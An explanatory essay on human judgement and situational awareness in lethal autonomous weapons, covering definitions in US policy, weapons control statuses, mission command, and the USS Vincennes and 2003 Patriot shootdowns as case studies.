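# Human judgement and situational awareness in decisions to use lethal autonomous weapons

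## What a commander delegates to an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s, flies over an area until it detects an enemy radar signal, then dives into the source. The US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome shoot down incoming missiles and rockets faster than any crew could choose among them. Newer drones with cameras and image-recognition software are meant to find vehicles and people by themselves. These targets are harder to recognise than a transmitting radar, because a lorry carrying soldiers looks much like one carrying farm workers. Armies want such drones largely because an enemy can jam the radio link on which a human pilot depends.

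Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade. In November 2026, they took a step towards an agreement to regulate these weapons, although the United States and Russia were among the reluctant countries, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

Much of the dispute is about whether delegating to an autonomous weapon is like delegating to a human subordinate. Commanders give orders and set limits, and their subordinates decide when to fire. Defenders of autonomous weapons see a machine with programmed limits as another such subordinate. Critics answer that a human subordinate understands the situation and can judge whether to kill, and that a machine cannot. Assessing the comparison first requires knowing which decisions the commander delegates to the machine.

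### The steps of an attack

Military writers call the sequence that leads to a strike the kill chain, and they divide it in various ways. Five steps are enough here: a person or a machine finds an object, identifies it, decides to attack it, strikes it and assesses the result.

People do nearly all the work in an attack with a remotely flown drone. In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande count three to six people behind one small drone on a typical Ukrainian or Russian mission. A pilot flies it, an operator watches the sensor feeds, an engineer prepares the payload and a commander decides whether to attack.

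A semi-autonomous weapon does some of the work around an operator's choice of target. It may search for targets, flag candidates, rank the targets an operator has chosen, time the shot or home in on the target. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that carries its own warhead, worked roughly like this. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), operators flew it for most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive, and the drone could keep pursuing a target they had selected even if it lost its link to them.

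A supervised autonomous weapon also chooses its targets, while an operator watches and can stop it. If the weapon is unsupervised, nobody can intervene. Russia's V2U drone, which appeared in Ukraine in 2025, is reportedly unsupervised. But Bondar and Mande think nobody has yet fielded a drone that performs the whole sequence by itself, though the V2U comes closest.

| Step | Remotely flown drone | Semi-autonomous weapon | Supervised autonomous weapon | Unsupervised autonomous weapon |
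|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Person, watching a video feed | Person, or machine pointing out candidates | Machine | Machine |
| Identify | Person | Person, often with a machine's suggestion | Machine | Machine |
| Decide | Person | Person | Machine, unless the operator stops it | Machine |
| Strike | Person steers and fires | Machine homes in on the chosen target | Machine; the operator can break off | Machine |
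| Assess | Person | Person | Person, with data from the machine | Person, afterwards, if another sensor can see the place |

In the last two columns, nobody has to look at the particular object and decide that it should be destroyed. The commander has already decided whether to attack, what kinds of object count as targets, where and for how long the weapon may search, and which weapon to send. Humans make these large decisions in all four columns. The commander delegates the matching of a general description to a particular object at a particular moment, and so also gives up the chance to notice when an object fits the description but attacking it would still be a mistake.

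A military can also change who starts each step without changing the weapon. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relays a Bloomberg report on an unpublished targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. Under the existing rules, a human operator initiates every action, whereas under the new doctrine AI would start some of the steps while a person supervises. A defence official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously.

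### Definitions, and the lack of an agreed one

The US Department of Defense classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. Its policy *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without ...". This includes supervised weapons, which can also attack without further input. A semi-autonomous weapon system is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The directive defines selecting as identifying a target or a specific group of targets for engagement, which covers the second and third of the five steps.

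The first definition depends on what a weapon can do and the second on what its users intend, and one machine can seem to fit both. The American arms company Anduril builds the Altius series of drones, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks among themselves. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", meaning one who supervises. But its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target. According to Just Security, this means that users operate the drones as semi-autonomous weapons.

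Whether a weapon counts as autonomous also depends on the meaning of "specific target group". The glossary's examples are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. The glossary excludes general classes of targets, even a class as narrow as a single model of tank. An operator who picks out six tanks in a wood has therefore selected targets, but a weapon sent to destroy whatever tanks of a given model it encounters is autonomous, because the operator has not selected its targets.

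These are one country's definitions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that international forums have no agreed definition. Sources also use the popular labels differently. The *Defense Primer* uses "human in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for supervised ones and "out of the loop" for fully autonomous ones. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on the subject, uses "on the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons and classes Phalanx and Iron Dome as "out of the loop" because a person may be able to intervene but reacts far more slowly than the machine.

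Agreement on terms would not settle every case either. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council covered the use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, in Libya's civil war. Some analysts concluded that the drone had attacked convoys and retreating fighters with no data link to an operator, and so counted as fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator carries out the drone's strike missions. The answer depends on how the people in Libya used the drone, so examining the hardware alone could not settle the question.

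Bondar and Mande want to extend the definition to any software that selects targets and directs other weapons onto them, even if the software runs only in a command post. The Pentagon could consider this change when it updates the directive. In June 2026 the President gave it 90 days to do so, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), but no new text appears to have come out since.

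### What an attacker has to know

Finding, identifying and deciding all require knowledge of the situation. The usual account of that knowledge is the model of situational awareness published in 1995 by Mica Endsley, an American engineer who worked on the problems of fighter pilots. The model has three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next.

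Suppose a sentry at a night-time checkpoint sees a pickup truck 200 metres away. The sentry perceives a white truck with its headlights off and four people in it, moving at about 60 kilometres an hour. The sentry begins to understand the situation by connecting this with the warning sign the truck has just passed without slowing. The sentry then projects that, at that speed, the truck will reach the barrier in twelve seconds. A mistake in perception will usually lead to mistakes in understanding and projection. But accurate perception guarantees very little, since the same truck at the same speed could be carrying a bomb or a woman in labour.

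Soldiers often mean something broader by situational awareness. US Army planning doctrine has staffs describe an area under eight headings, including politics and society as well as military forces and the physical environment. At the checkpoint, this wider awareness might include knowing that the district's only maternity clinic lies behind the barrier, that residents drive without headlights because drones search for lights, or that the local militia agreed to a truce last week. The sentry cannot see any of this by looking at the truck, but all of it helps in judging what the truck probably is.

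Endsley's model describes people, so it can be applied to a weapon only by asking which of these jobs the weapon's software performs. Whether those jobs are enough depends heavily on the target. Iron Dome's radar detects a rocket, and its computer works out from the rocket's speed and direction where it will land. A rocket heading for a town is a threat whatever the local politics, so perception and projection are almost enough. They are far from enough for the truck, which might have an innocent explanation.

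The law of war requires some of this knowledge, chiefly through three duties. The duty of distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at fighters and military objects. They must therefore know what a target is and, if it is a person, what that person is doing, because a civilian who joins the fighting loses protection while doing so, and a fighter who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight gains it.

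Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The attacker must therefore forecast both what the explosion will do to people near the target and how much military advantage destroying the target will bring. No sensor pointed at the target can supply the second forecast. A bridge, for example, matters a great deal on the day an enemy column plans to cross it, but perhaps not at all a week later.

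The rule of precautions requires attackers to do what they feasibly can to verify the target, choose means and timing that spare civilians, and call off the attack if it proves unlawful. Their information must stay current after launch. If a bus pulls up beside the target, a lawful attack may become one that must be stopped, and with an unsupervised weapon, only the software could detect the bus.

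All three duties bind people, whatever the machine does. *Warfare* nonetheless concludes that an army could not use a machine unless the machine could understand context and tell proper targets from improper ones. That seems stronger than the law requires. A commander who sends a Harpy against an air-defence radar in empty desert may have met all three duties before launch, even though the Harpy understands nothing. The duties would be much harder to meet over a city, where the radar may stand next to a hospital.

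### Judgement before launch, control after it

The desert case works because judgement and control differ. Human judgement is a person's informed assessment of whether to use force in the circumstances, and a person can complete it before the weapon is launched. Control implies the power to redirect or stop the weapon after launch. A person can have either with very little of the other. The Harpy's commander exercised judgement but had no control after launch. An operator with two seconds to press a stop button has some control but almost no time to judge.

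America's Directive 3000.09 puts many autonomous weapons through a senior-level review and requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), this entails little control, since a person must assess the setting and decide to deploy the weapon, but the weapon can then operate autonomously. The word "appropriate" is deliberately loose. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level of judgement depends on the environment in which the weapon operates.

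Britain's policy uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight", according to a comparison of allied policies on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site. Many critics of autonomous weapons want a stronger standard, meaningful human control, by which they mean that people should have enough information, time and power over a weapon to be answerable for what it attacks.

One reason for wanting more is that a judgement made in advance can become outdated. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks, which aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt them one at a time, because the commander approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists. It is equally unclear whether the commander would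 be liable, under the doctrine of command responsibility, for an unlawful strike that followed. The drones have only a description of a tank and the boundaries of a search area. A lieutenant leading soldiers on the same mission would probably know why the brigade wanted to attack those tanks, and could work out whether a lone tank beside a farmhouse was still worth attacking.

Defenders of the drones can reply that lieutenants also get this wrong, and the better advocates of human judgement do not deny it. Ramos (2026) draws on service with a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 to argue for human judgement, but acknowledges in the title, *We Shot the Wrong People*, that soldiers make terrible mistakes.

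The dispute involves two claims that people often conflate. The first is that delegating to a machine is like delegating to a subordinate, because in both cases a commander sets the aim and limits beforehand, gives up the individual decisions and remains responsible for having done so. The second is that a machine lacks the situational awareness, in both the broad sense and Endsley's, and the moral discernment that make a subordinate fit to receive such orders. Moral discernment is the ability to see what matters morally and to decide whether to carry out a killing that the rules permit. Both claims could be true, since orders may have the same form even when their recipients differ in these abilities. The first claim is weaker if programmed limits cannot replace a subordinate's understanding. The second is weaker if human subordinates who are tired, frightened and have only seconds to choose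 turn out to have little of the awareness people credit them with.

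## Weapons control orders: commanding a machine like a subordinate unit

The comparison between machines and subordinates is most convincing in air defence. A crew that sees an aircraft coming may have less than a minute to fire, and senior commanders cannot study every radar track in that time. They therefore decide in advance how sure a crew must be of a target before firing, and the crew applies that standard to each aircraft it detects. Someone who sets an autonomous weapon's limits and switches it on does something very similar.

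### Hold, tight and free

An advance order of this kind is a weapons control status, and the air-defence manual of the U.S. Army (2020) lists three. Under weapons hold, the strictest, a unit may fire only in self-defence or when a superior orders it to. Weapons tight, the normal status, allows a unit to fire only at targets it has identified as hostile. Weapons free allows it to fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly.

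Weapons tight and weapons free set different rules for firing on an aircraft that nobody can classify. Under weapons tight, a crew must wait for evidence that the aircraft is hostile. Under weapons free, the crew may shoot it down unless there is evidence that it is friendly.

A separate list, the hostile criteria, sets out what counts as evidence of hostility. An aircraft may meet the criteria if it begins an attack, appears to be in an attack posture or fails to send the right friendly code. A computer can easily check a code, but it is harder to tell whether an aircraft descending towards a base is attacking or trying to land.

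The commander of air defences for a theatre of war, or a subordinate with delegated authority, sets a status for a particular area and period. The status can apply to one kind of weapon, one block of airspace or one type of aircraft, so a battery might be free against missiles and tight against helicopters. According to the U.S. Army's *Techniques for Combined Arms for Air Defense*, the same statuses apply to soldiers who fire small arms at aircraft.

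A superior can override the status for a single target. "Hold fire" stops an attack at once, and the crew must, if possible, divert or destroy a missile already in flight. One such order, "engage hold", already governs a machine's behaviour by preventing a Patriot battery in automatic mode from attacking a specified target by itself.

The Army also has rules for "autonomous operations", its term for when a unit of soldiers loses all contact with headquarters. The status in force when contact failed normally stays in force, and any changes that headquarters had already scheduled take effect on time. Software could easily follow both rules. But the unit's commander also takes full responsibility for what the unit fires at, and a drone has nobody on board who could take that responsibility.

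### A proposal to give machines the same orders

The American Mind's *Machines Under Command* proposes governing autonomous weapons through these three statuses. According to Fox News' *Will Thibeau*, its author is a US Army veteran who has worked for the data company Palantir and directs the American Military Project at the Claremont Institute. The institute, a conservative think tank, publishes The American Mind. Blaze Media ran the same text on 28 June as Thibeau's *How the United States can take the lead in autonomous warfare* (2026).

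Thibeau argues that soldiers do not need permission for every shot because their commander makes the controlling judgement when setting the weapons control status. The usual objection, that a machine cannot tell a fighter from a civilian, matters only where they are hard to tell apart. In a declared conflict zone in the Taiwan Strait, warships are large and distinctive, few civilian vessels remain, and enemy missiles arrive faster than people can react. Thibeau would allow weapons free or weapons tight there. In downtown Tehran, where fighters and civilians share the streets, the same machine should be under weapons hold, with a person authorising each attack.

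The proportion of wrong targets depends heavily on the setting. In a hypothetical example, software correctly recognises 95 per cent of enemy targets and mistakes 2 per cent of civilian objects for enemy ones. Among 20 warships and 2 civilian ships, it would on average pick out 19 warships and 0.04 civilian ships, or about one wrong target in 480. Among 20 military vehicles and 5,000 civilian ones in a city, it would pick out 19 military vehicles and 100 civilian ones with the same error rates, so more than four in five of its targets would be civilian.

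The same calculation shows that Thibeau's example depends heavily on there being few or no civilian ships in the area. The Taiwan Strait is a busy shipping route in peacetime. If 500 merchant and fishing vessels were still there, the software would select 10 of them along with its 19 warships. An enemy could also create this problem deliberately by sailing among freighters or putting missiles on fishing boats.

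Weapons free is unsuitable for machines at sea, even when traffic is light. Its wording alone would allow an attack on a neutral freighter, because the freighter is not "friendly". A human crew would know that the law of war still protected the freighter, but a machine following only the wording would treat it as a permitted target. Thibeau's own example treats warships with a certain signature as presumptively hostile, which is weapons tight with the signature as the criterion for hostility. Weapons free makes more sense against ballistic missiles, which have a distinctive trajectory and no civilian equivalent.

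Weapons hold has a different problem, because it leaves units the right of self-defence. Under the Army's techniques manual, that right takes precedence over every other rule of engagement and covers responses to "demonstrated hostile intent". An armed robot under the same order could open fire in Tehran because its software had classed a man lifting a pipe as an attacker. Thibeau avoids this by having a person authorise each attack, which is sensible, since losing a robot costs only money. But the robot is then under a stricter order than soldiers on the same street, and it is no longer an autonomous weapon, so the proposal amounts to a ban on autonomous weapons in cities.

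Thibeau wants the military to write all this into doctrine, so that a named officer is responsible for each status and the most permissive ones are available only in simple environments. *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future* (Turse, 2026) reported that Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. That command may soon be an obvious place to write such doctrine.

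### Mission command and the grasp of intent

A weapons control status restricts what a unit may do. Armies also give orders that state an aim and leave subordinates to choose the means, a style known as mission command. The U.S. Army's doctrine on mission command, *ADP 6-0* (2019), gives a practical reason for it: "No single person is ever sufficiently informed to make every important decision". Subordinates often understand the situation around them better than their superiors do.

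The idea goes back to Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857. He thought no plan could be certain beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, and he wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders. The approach entered German regulations in 1888. Officers were to respond to the situation as they saw it, even if that meant departing from earlier instructions.

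For this to work, subordinates need to know the commander's intent, a short statement of what the operation is for and how it should end. *The Science and Art of Command* (From the Green Notebook, 2022) quotes the Army's definition, which adds that subordinates should be able to pursue the intended result "even when the operation does not unfold as planned". If a lieutenant is ordered to seize a bridge so that the brigade can cross a river by morning, and the enemy blows up the bridge, the lieutenant can look for a ford.

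Some officers want to extend mission command to machines. In *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Michael (2020), a US Air Force major, argues that the principles of mission command would keep the commander as the ultimate decision-maker and put trust at the centre. He cites a survey by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider of the troops who direct air strikes and artillery. The troops considered drones riskier and less trustworthy than crewed aircraft, but those with more experience of drones were more likely to prefer them. That is encouraging, but most military drones at the time were flown remotely by human pilots, so the troops may have been learning to trust pilots rather than software.

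Mission command gives decisions to the person on the spot because that person knows more. A drone may have the best view, but it lacks most of the knowledge needed to interpret what it records. If a brigade delegates to drones instead of a platoon, it centralises command, because decisions that the platoon leader would have made at the scene pass to the staff officers who choose the settings and the engineers who trained the software.

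Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) warn in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* that automation may end mission command. They argue that when distant headquarters can see the same picture as a squad, a commander may turn from a coach into a chess player.

In *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)*, the UK Ministry of Defence once defined fully autonomous weapons as machines "with the ability to understand higher-level intent" and to choose a course of action without human oversight. Even the Harpy does not meet that definition, so a government could have renounced fully autonomous weapons and still bought Harpys. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to Parliament, Watts objected that the definition set a very high and possibly unattainable bar and differed from those of many other states.

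The ministry has since withdrawn the publication and replaced it with *UK Air Power*, a general doctrine for air operations. The ministry's *UK Terminology Supplement to NATOTerm* (2023) requires British personnel to look for definitions first in the Concise Oxford English Dictionary, then in NATO's terminology database and finally in a national list. Watts wanted any future British definition of autonomous weapons to leave out higher-level intent. That seems right for a definition, which has to cover the weapons that exist, but the old wording does describe what a machine would need before it could take orders as a lieutenant does.

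### One order for a platoon leader and a drone

Suppose a brigade commander gives the order "stop vehicles on this road until dawn". The enemy garrison in the next town is short of ammunition, and the brigade plans to attack it in the morning.

A platoon leader who knows this can work out much of what the order leaves open. "Stop" might mean turning back a car, searching a van or firing at an armoured carrier. "Vehicles" presumably excludes ambulances, but the platoon leader asks to make sure. At two in the morning, the platoon leader reports that most of the traffic is families leaving the town and asks whether the brigade still wants to stop them. When ammunition lorries start crossing at a ford half a kilometre away, the platoon leader sends a squad there, though the order mentioned only the road.

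A loitering munition, a drone that circles and then dives on its target like the Harpy, can stop a vehicle only by destroying it. Before launch, someone on the brigade's staff has to turn the order into settings. These might limit attacks to lorries and armoured vehicles, excluding cars, on a three-kilometre strip of road until 05:40, and require a minimum confidence score. Fresh munitions would take over as batteries run down. Each setting fixes in advance a decision that the platoon leader could have left until a vehicle appeared.

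| Feature | Platoon leader | Loitering munition |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp of purpose | Knows that the aim is to keep ammunition from the garrison | Has a target list, an area and an end time |
| Vague terms | Interprets "stop" differently for a car and an armoured carrier | Staff must define every term before launch |
| Questions and reports | Asks about ambulances; reports the families on the road | May send video and confidence scores while the link lasts |
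| Initiative | Covers the ford | Keeps watching the road |
| Unlawful orders | Has a duty to refuse, but may obey | Carries out any settings that the software accepts |
| Training and trust | Superiors have seen this officer work under pressure | Engineers have tested it in some conditions; an update may change how it behaves |
| Fear | May fire too soon to protect the platoon | Has no life to protect |
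| Punishment | A court martial can punish, and the prospect may deter | Only the people behind it can face punishment |
| Identical errors | Forty officers tend to make different mistakes | Forty copies can all make the same one |

The entries on purpose and vague terms reflect the narrow recognition software that such munitions typically carry. Other AI systems can do more. The staff could use a general-purpose language model to check the order, raise questions about ambulances, point out the ford and write better settings. But to replace the platoon leader at two in the morning, the munition would need such a model on board or reachable by radio, and sensors good enough to show who was in the lorries.

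Machines have an advantage over soldiers when fear might affect the decision to fire. A platoon leader who waits for a closer look at a speeding car may risk the platoon's lives. Losing a munition only costs money, so the staff can set it to make a second pass and leave the car alone if any doubt remains.

Trust is a mixed advantage for people, as Ramos found in Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a firefight in the Khowst mountains, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers reported movement and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos trusted these soldiers and authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong place and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks that AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the reports.

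Soldiers also refuse unlawful orders less reliably than their duty to refuse suggests. American military law does not protect a soldier who carries out an order that any person of ordinary sense would know to be unlawful. When Lieutenant William Calley ordered soldiers to shoot villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in March 1968, a few refused, but many obeyed, and hundreds of people died. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, protected fleeing civilians by landing between them and American troops. In 1971 a court martial convicted Calley, who said that he too had been following orders.

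With autonomous weapons, nobody at the scene could refuse. The people who load the target settings still could, but there are fewer of them and they would not see the villagers. Programmers can block attacks on listed places such as hospitals. This safeguard is useful, but it differs from refusal because someone with enough authority can have the list changed.

One problem with identical errors is that they make a large number of mistaken attacks more likely, even when the average number stays the same. For example, 40 platoons on 40 roads might each meet a lorry loaded with drainpipes and have a 10 per cent chance of mistaking it for a rocket launcher. If their mistakes are independent, about four platoons will attack, and very rarely more than ten. If 40 munitions with the same error rate run the same software and receive the same sensor data, there is a 10 per cent chance that all of them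 will attack and a 90 per cent chance that none will.

Real mistakes fall between these extremes. Soldiers share briefings and rumours, and munitions approach from different angles. Engineers can also correct a known fault in every munition at once, which isn't possible with lieutenants. But the worry applies beyond weapons. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn that strategic commanders who rely on shared models may lose the variety of thinking that lets people notice what the models miss.

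### Whether trust in commanders carries over

Some critics doubt that commanders would set the orders for autonomous weapons responsibly. Thibeau replies that this objection "proves too much". Commanders already set the same orders for people, and civilians die when those orders are bad. If the public accepts that, Thibeau argues, it cannot consistently refuse to trust the same commanders with machines.

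This is a good answer to critics who think officers are too reckless to choose a status, but not to those who trust the officer and doubt the machine. Under weapons tight, a unit may fire at targets it has identified as hostile, so the order's effect depends on who or what identifies them. A doctor can tell an experienced nurse to give morphine "as needed" but has to set a dose and a minimum interval for a pump, however trustworthy the doctor is.

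If a commander gives a badly chosen order that covers 100 lorries nobody should attack, a platoon might attack 20 and spare the other 80 because something looks wrong, such as children's bicycles tied to a roof. A munition that correctly recognised every one as a lorry would attack all 100, so the same mistake by the commander would do five times the damage.

Defenders can reply that frightened soldiers also attack vehicles that the order does not cover. If the platoon hits 30 of those and the munition hits none, the totals are 50 for the platoon and 100 for the munition. If the platoon hits 90 of them, its total rises to 110, which is worse than the munition's. The argument from trust therefore depends on how often units catch a bad order and how often they add errors of their own. These rates probably differ a lot between a radar crew and a tired platoon at a roadblock.

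### Limits in place of judgement

The morphine pump analogy also supports the defenders' case. Hospitals let patients press a button for another dose because limits on the dose and interval make the pump's inability to judge pain much less important. Limits on place, time and target type could similarly reduce the need for a weapon to exercise judgement. For example, a weapon confined to an area without buses would not need to recognise a school bus. As Thibeau points out, Directive 3000.09 already requires designs that confine each engagement to a period and an area consistent with the commander's intentions.

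International law has accepted this kind of substitution before. A contact mine explodes when any hull strikes it and cannot tell a warship from a ferry. The 1907 Hague convention on naval mines compensates for this with a time limit, forbidding unanchored mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them.

Ramos opposes autonomous weapons in close ground combat but thinks they may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace. Thibeau and Ramos therefore mostly agree on where the weapons could be used, but they give different reasons for the limits. Thibeau thinks the obstacle in a city is that targets are hard to tell apart, a problem that better sensors and software might reduce. Ramos thinks close combat requires a kind of judgement that more data and computing power will not supply.

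The defenders' reply is convincing if few harmless things in the area resemble the target, the commander has good grounds for believing this, and it stays true until the weapon stops searching. The last condition is the easiest to overlook. An area of sea that is empty at noon may contain ferries full of evacuees by three o'clock. A human crew might see the ferries or hear them on the radio, and could hold its fire without waiting for a new weapons control status.

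This suggests that machines need a different rule from people when they lose contact. The Army lets a cut-off unit keep its last weapons control status because an officer is there to notice when it no longer fits the situation. A machine has no such officer with it, so a permissive status should expire after a short fixed period and revert to weapons hold unless the commander renews it. However, an enemy could then disarm the weapon by jamming the link for long enough. A longer period would make this harder, but the weapon would be attacking based on older information.

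## Two air-defence errors: USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

A unit's right to defend itself overrides its weapons control status, so a few people who think they are about to be hit can decide to fire. In July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired in self-defence and shot down an Iranian airliner. In March 2003, a Patriot air-defence crew in Kuwait did the same to a British Tornado jet. Later in the Iraq war, another Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. The computers on Vincennes had tracked the airliner correctly, but the crew misreported what it was doing. In the Patriot incidents, the computers were wrong and the operators trusted them.

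### Seven minutes aboard Vincennes

Vincennes was in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War, when both countries were attacking merchant ships and the US Navy was escorting tankers. After an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark in May 1987, the Navy told its captains they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. In the days before 3 July 1988, intelligence reports warned of an attack over the American holiday weekend. Iran had also just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both military aircraft and airliners.

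That morning, Iranian gunboats fired on the ship's helicopter, and at 10:13 Vincennes opened fire on the boats. Four minutes later, Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas 27 minutes late. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry into the shootdown, which the US Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Aegis, the ship's combat system, had recorded the airliner's position, height and identification code on tape second by second, so Fogarty's team could compare the recordings with what the crew remembered.

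| Local time | What the ship's system recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 nautical miles away, just airborne, sending a civilian code | An operator labels the aircraft as unknown and assumed hostile |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, same code | The identification supervisor reports a military code associated with Iranian F-14s |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | An officer jumps up and suggests a commercial aircraft; the captain raises a hand in acknowledgement |
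| 10:22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet, climbing | The captain had planned to fire at this range but waits |
| 10:23 | 14 miles, 12,000 feet, about 380 knots | An operator repeatedly calls out that the aircraft is descending and speeding up; the captain decides to fire |
| 10:24 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet when the first missile hits | Several crew members later remember about 7,800 feet |

The two missiles killed all 290 people on board. One supervisor remembered a real altitude reading of 7,800 feet but was wrong about when it occurred. The aircraft passed through that height 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell towards the sea.

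Captain Will Rogers was fighting the gunboats the whole time. A round jammed in one of the ship's two large guns, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the desks. Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and forty seconds after he first heard of the aircraft. The pilot answered none of the radio warnings, probably because he was busy with air traffic control and not listening to the distress frequency. *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), published by the diplomatic history association ADST, places the ship in Iranian territorial waters at the time, although the crew said in their warnings that it was in international waters.

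### Why the crew reported a dive

Fogarty's team had a good explanation for the military code. The identification supervisor had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but his equipment stayed set to receive replies from the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Radio signals carried unusually far in that day's weather, so a reply from a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have appeared on his console as if it came from the airliner.

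The false reports of a dive were harder to explain, because the operator who made them had a read-out that showed a climb. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings had closed, suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once the operator was sure an F-14 was attacking, stress led him to fit new data to that belief. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, which was that the operator had confused range with altitude, or had called out falling ranges that others took for altitudes. Fogarty concluded that the ship's data link had not confused the airliner with another aircraft, although it had first listed the airliner under the number 4474, which by 10:22 belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away.

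Nobody caught the mistake, whatever its cause. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him and given him radio duties, which left an inexperienced officer in the coordinator's post. The large screens could not show altitude. The senior air-defence officer had a smaller read-out that would have shown at a glance that the aircraft was climbing, but he trusted the operators and told the inquiry, "I had no reason to doubt them." A 1992 thesis listed in The Black Vault's *Shootdown Iran Air Flight 655 July 3 1988* explains the disaster through organisational and contextual factors like these, whereas other studies had concentrated on stress.

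The officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about whether the correct altitude would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's system. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a dive may have been pivotal. But Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because a fighter at 13,000 feet could still have attacked the ship.

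A nearby frigate, USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft, and its captain judged it harmless. That gives some support to Crist, since a captain could evidently reach this judgement with similar radar data. However, the captain of Sides was not fighting gunboats, and he based his judgement partly on how far from his ship the aircraft would pass.

Fogarty recommended that the large screens have an option to display altitude and that the identification equipment automatically follow a selected aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon also planned psychological testing for Aegis operators and disciplined nobody.

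### Two aircraft lost to Patriot

Patriot batteries use radar and computers to track aircraft and missiles and to guide interceptors towards them. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise firing, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who has worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where there are far more aircraft to confuse with missiles.

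In Iraq in 2003, Patriot's main job was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, judged it substantially successful. Batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and certainly or probably stopped every one. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles.

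The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. As it began to descend, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The Patriot crew saw a symbol showing such a missile coming straight at them, and the system's identification query got no answer. They fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

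The British inquiry, summarised in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were far too broad. They covered missiles from all over the world, when the crew only needed to consider those that Iraq might have. The Tornado's encrypted identification system had a fault, most likely a power failure, which the cockpit instruments did not show. The Patriot battery could not use a simpler, unencrypted system instead because it had not loaded the codes.

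The crew also knew little about the other aircraft around them. The battery was largely cut off from headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could reach its battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought more information about the surrounding airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado. Waiting would probably have helped as well, because the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

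Accounts differ on how long the crew could have waited. The British inquiry gives about a minute, and US Central Command's report, quoted by FlightGlobal, gives less than a minute. According to the US report, the newly trained operators were also monitoring up to 50 tracks. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an assessment of how the Army had fitted the system to its operators, gives less than ten seconds. The estimates may count from different moments, but even a minute is little time to investigate an aircraft that does not identify itself.

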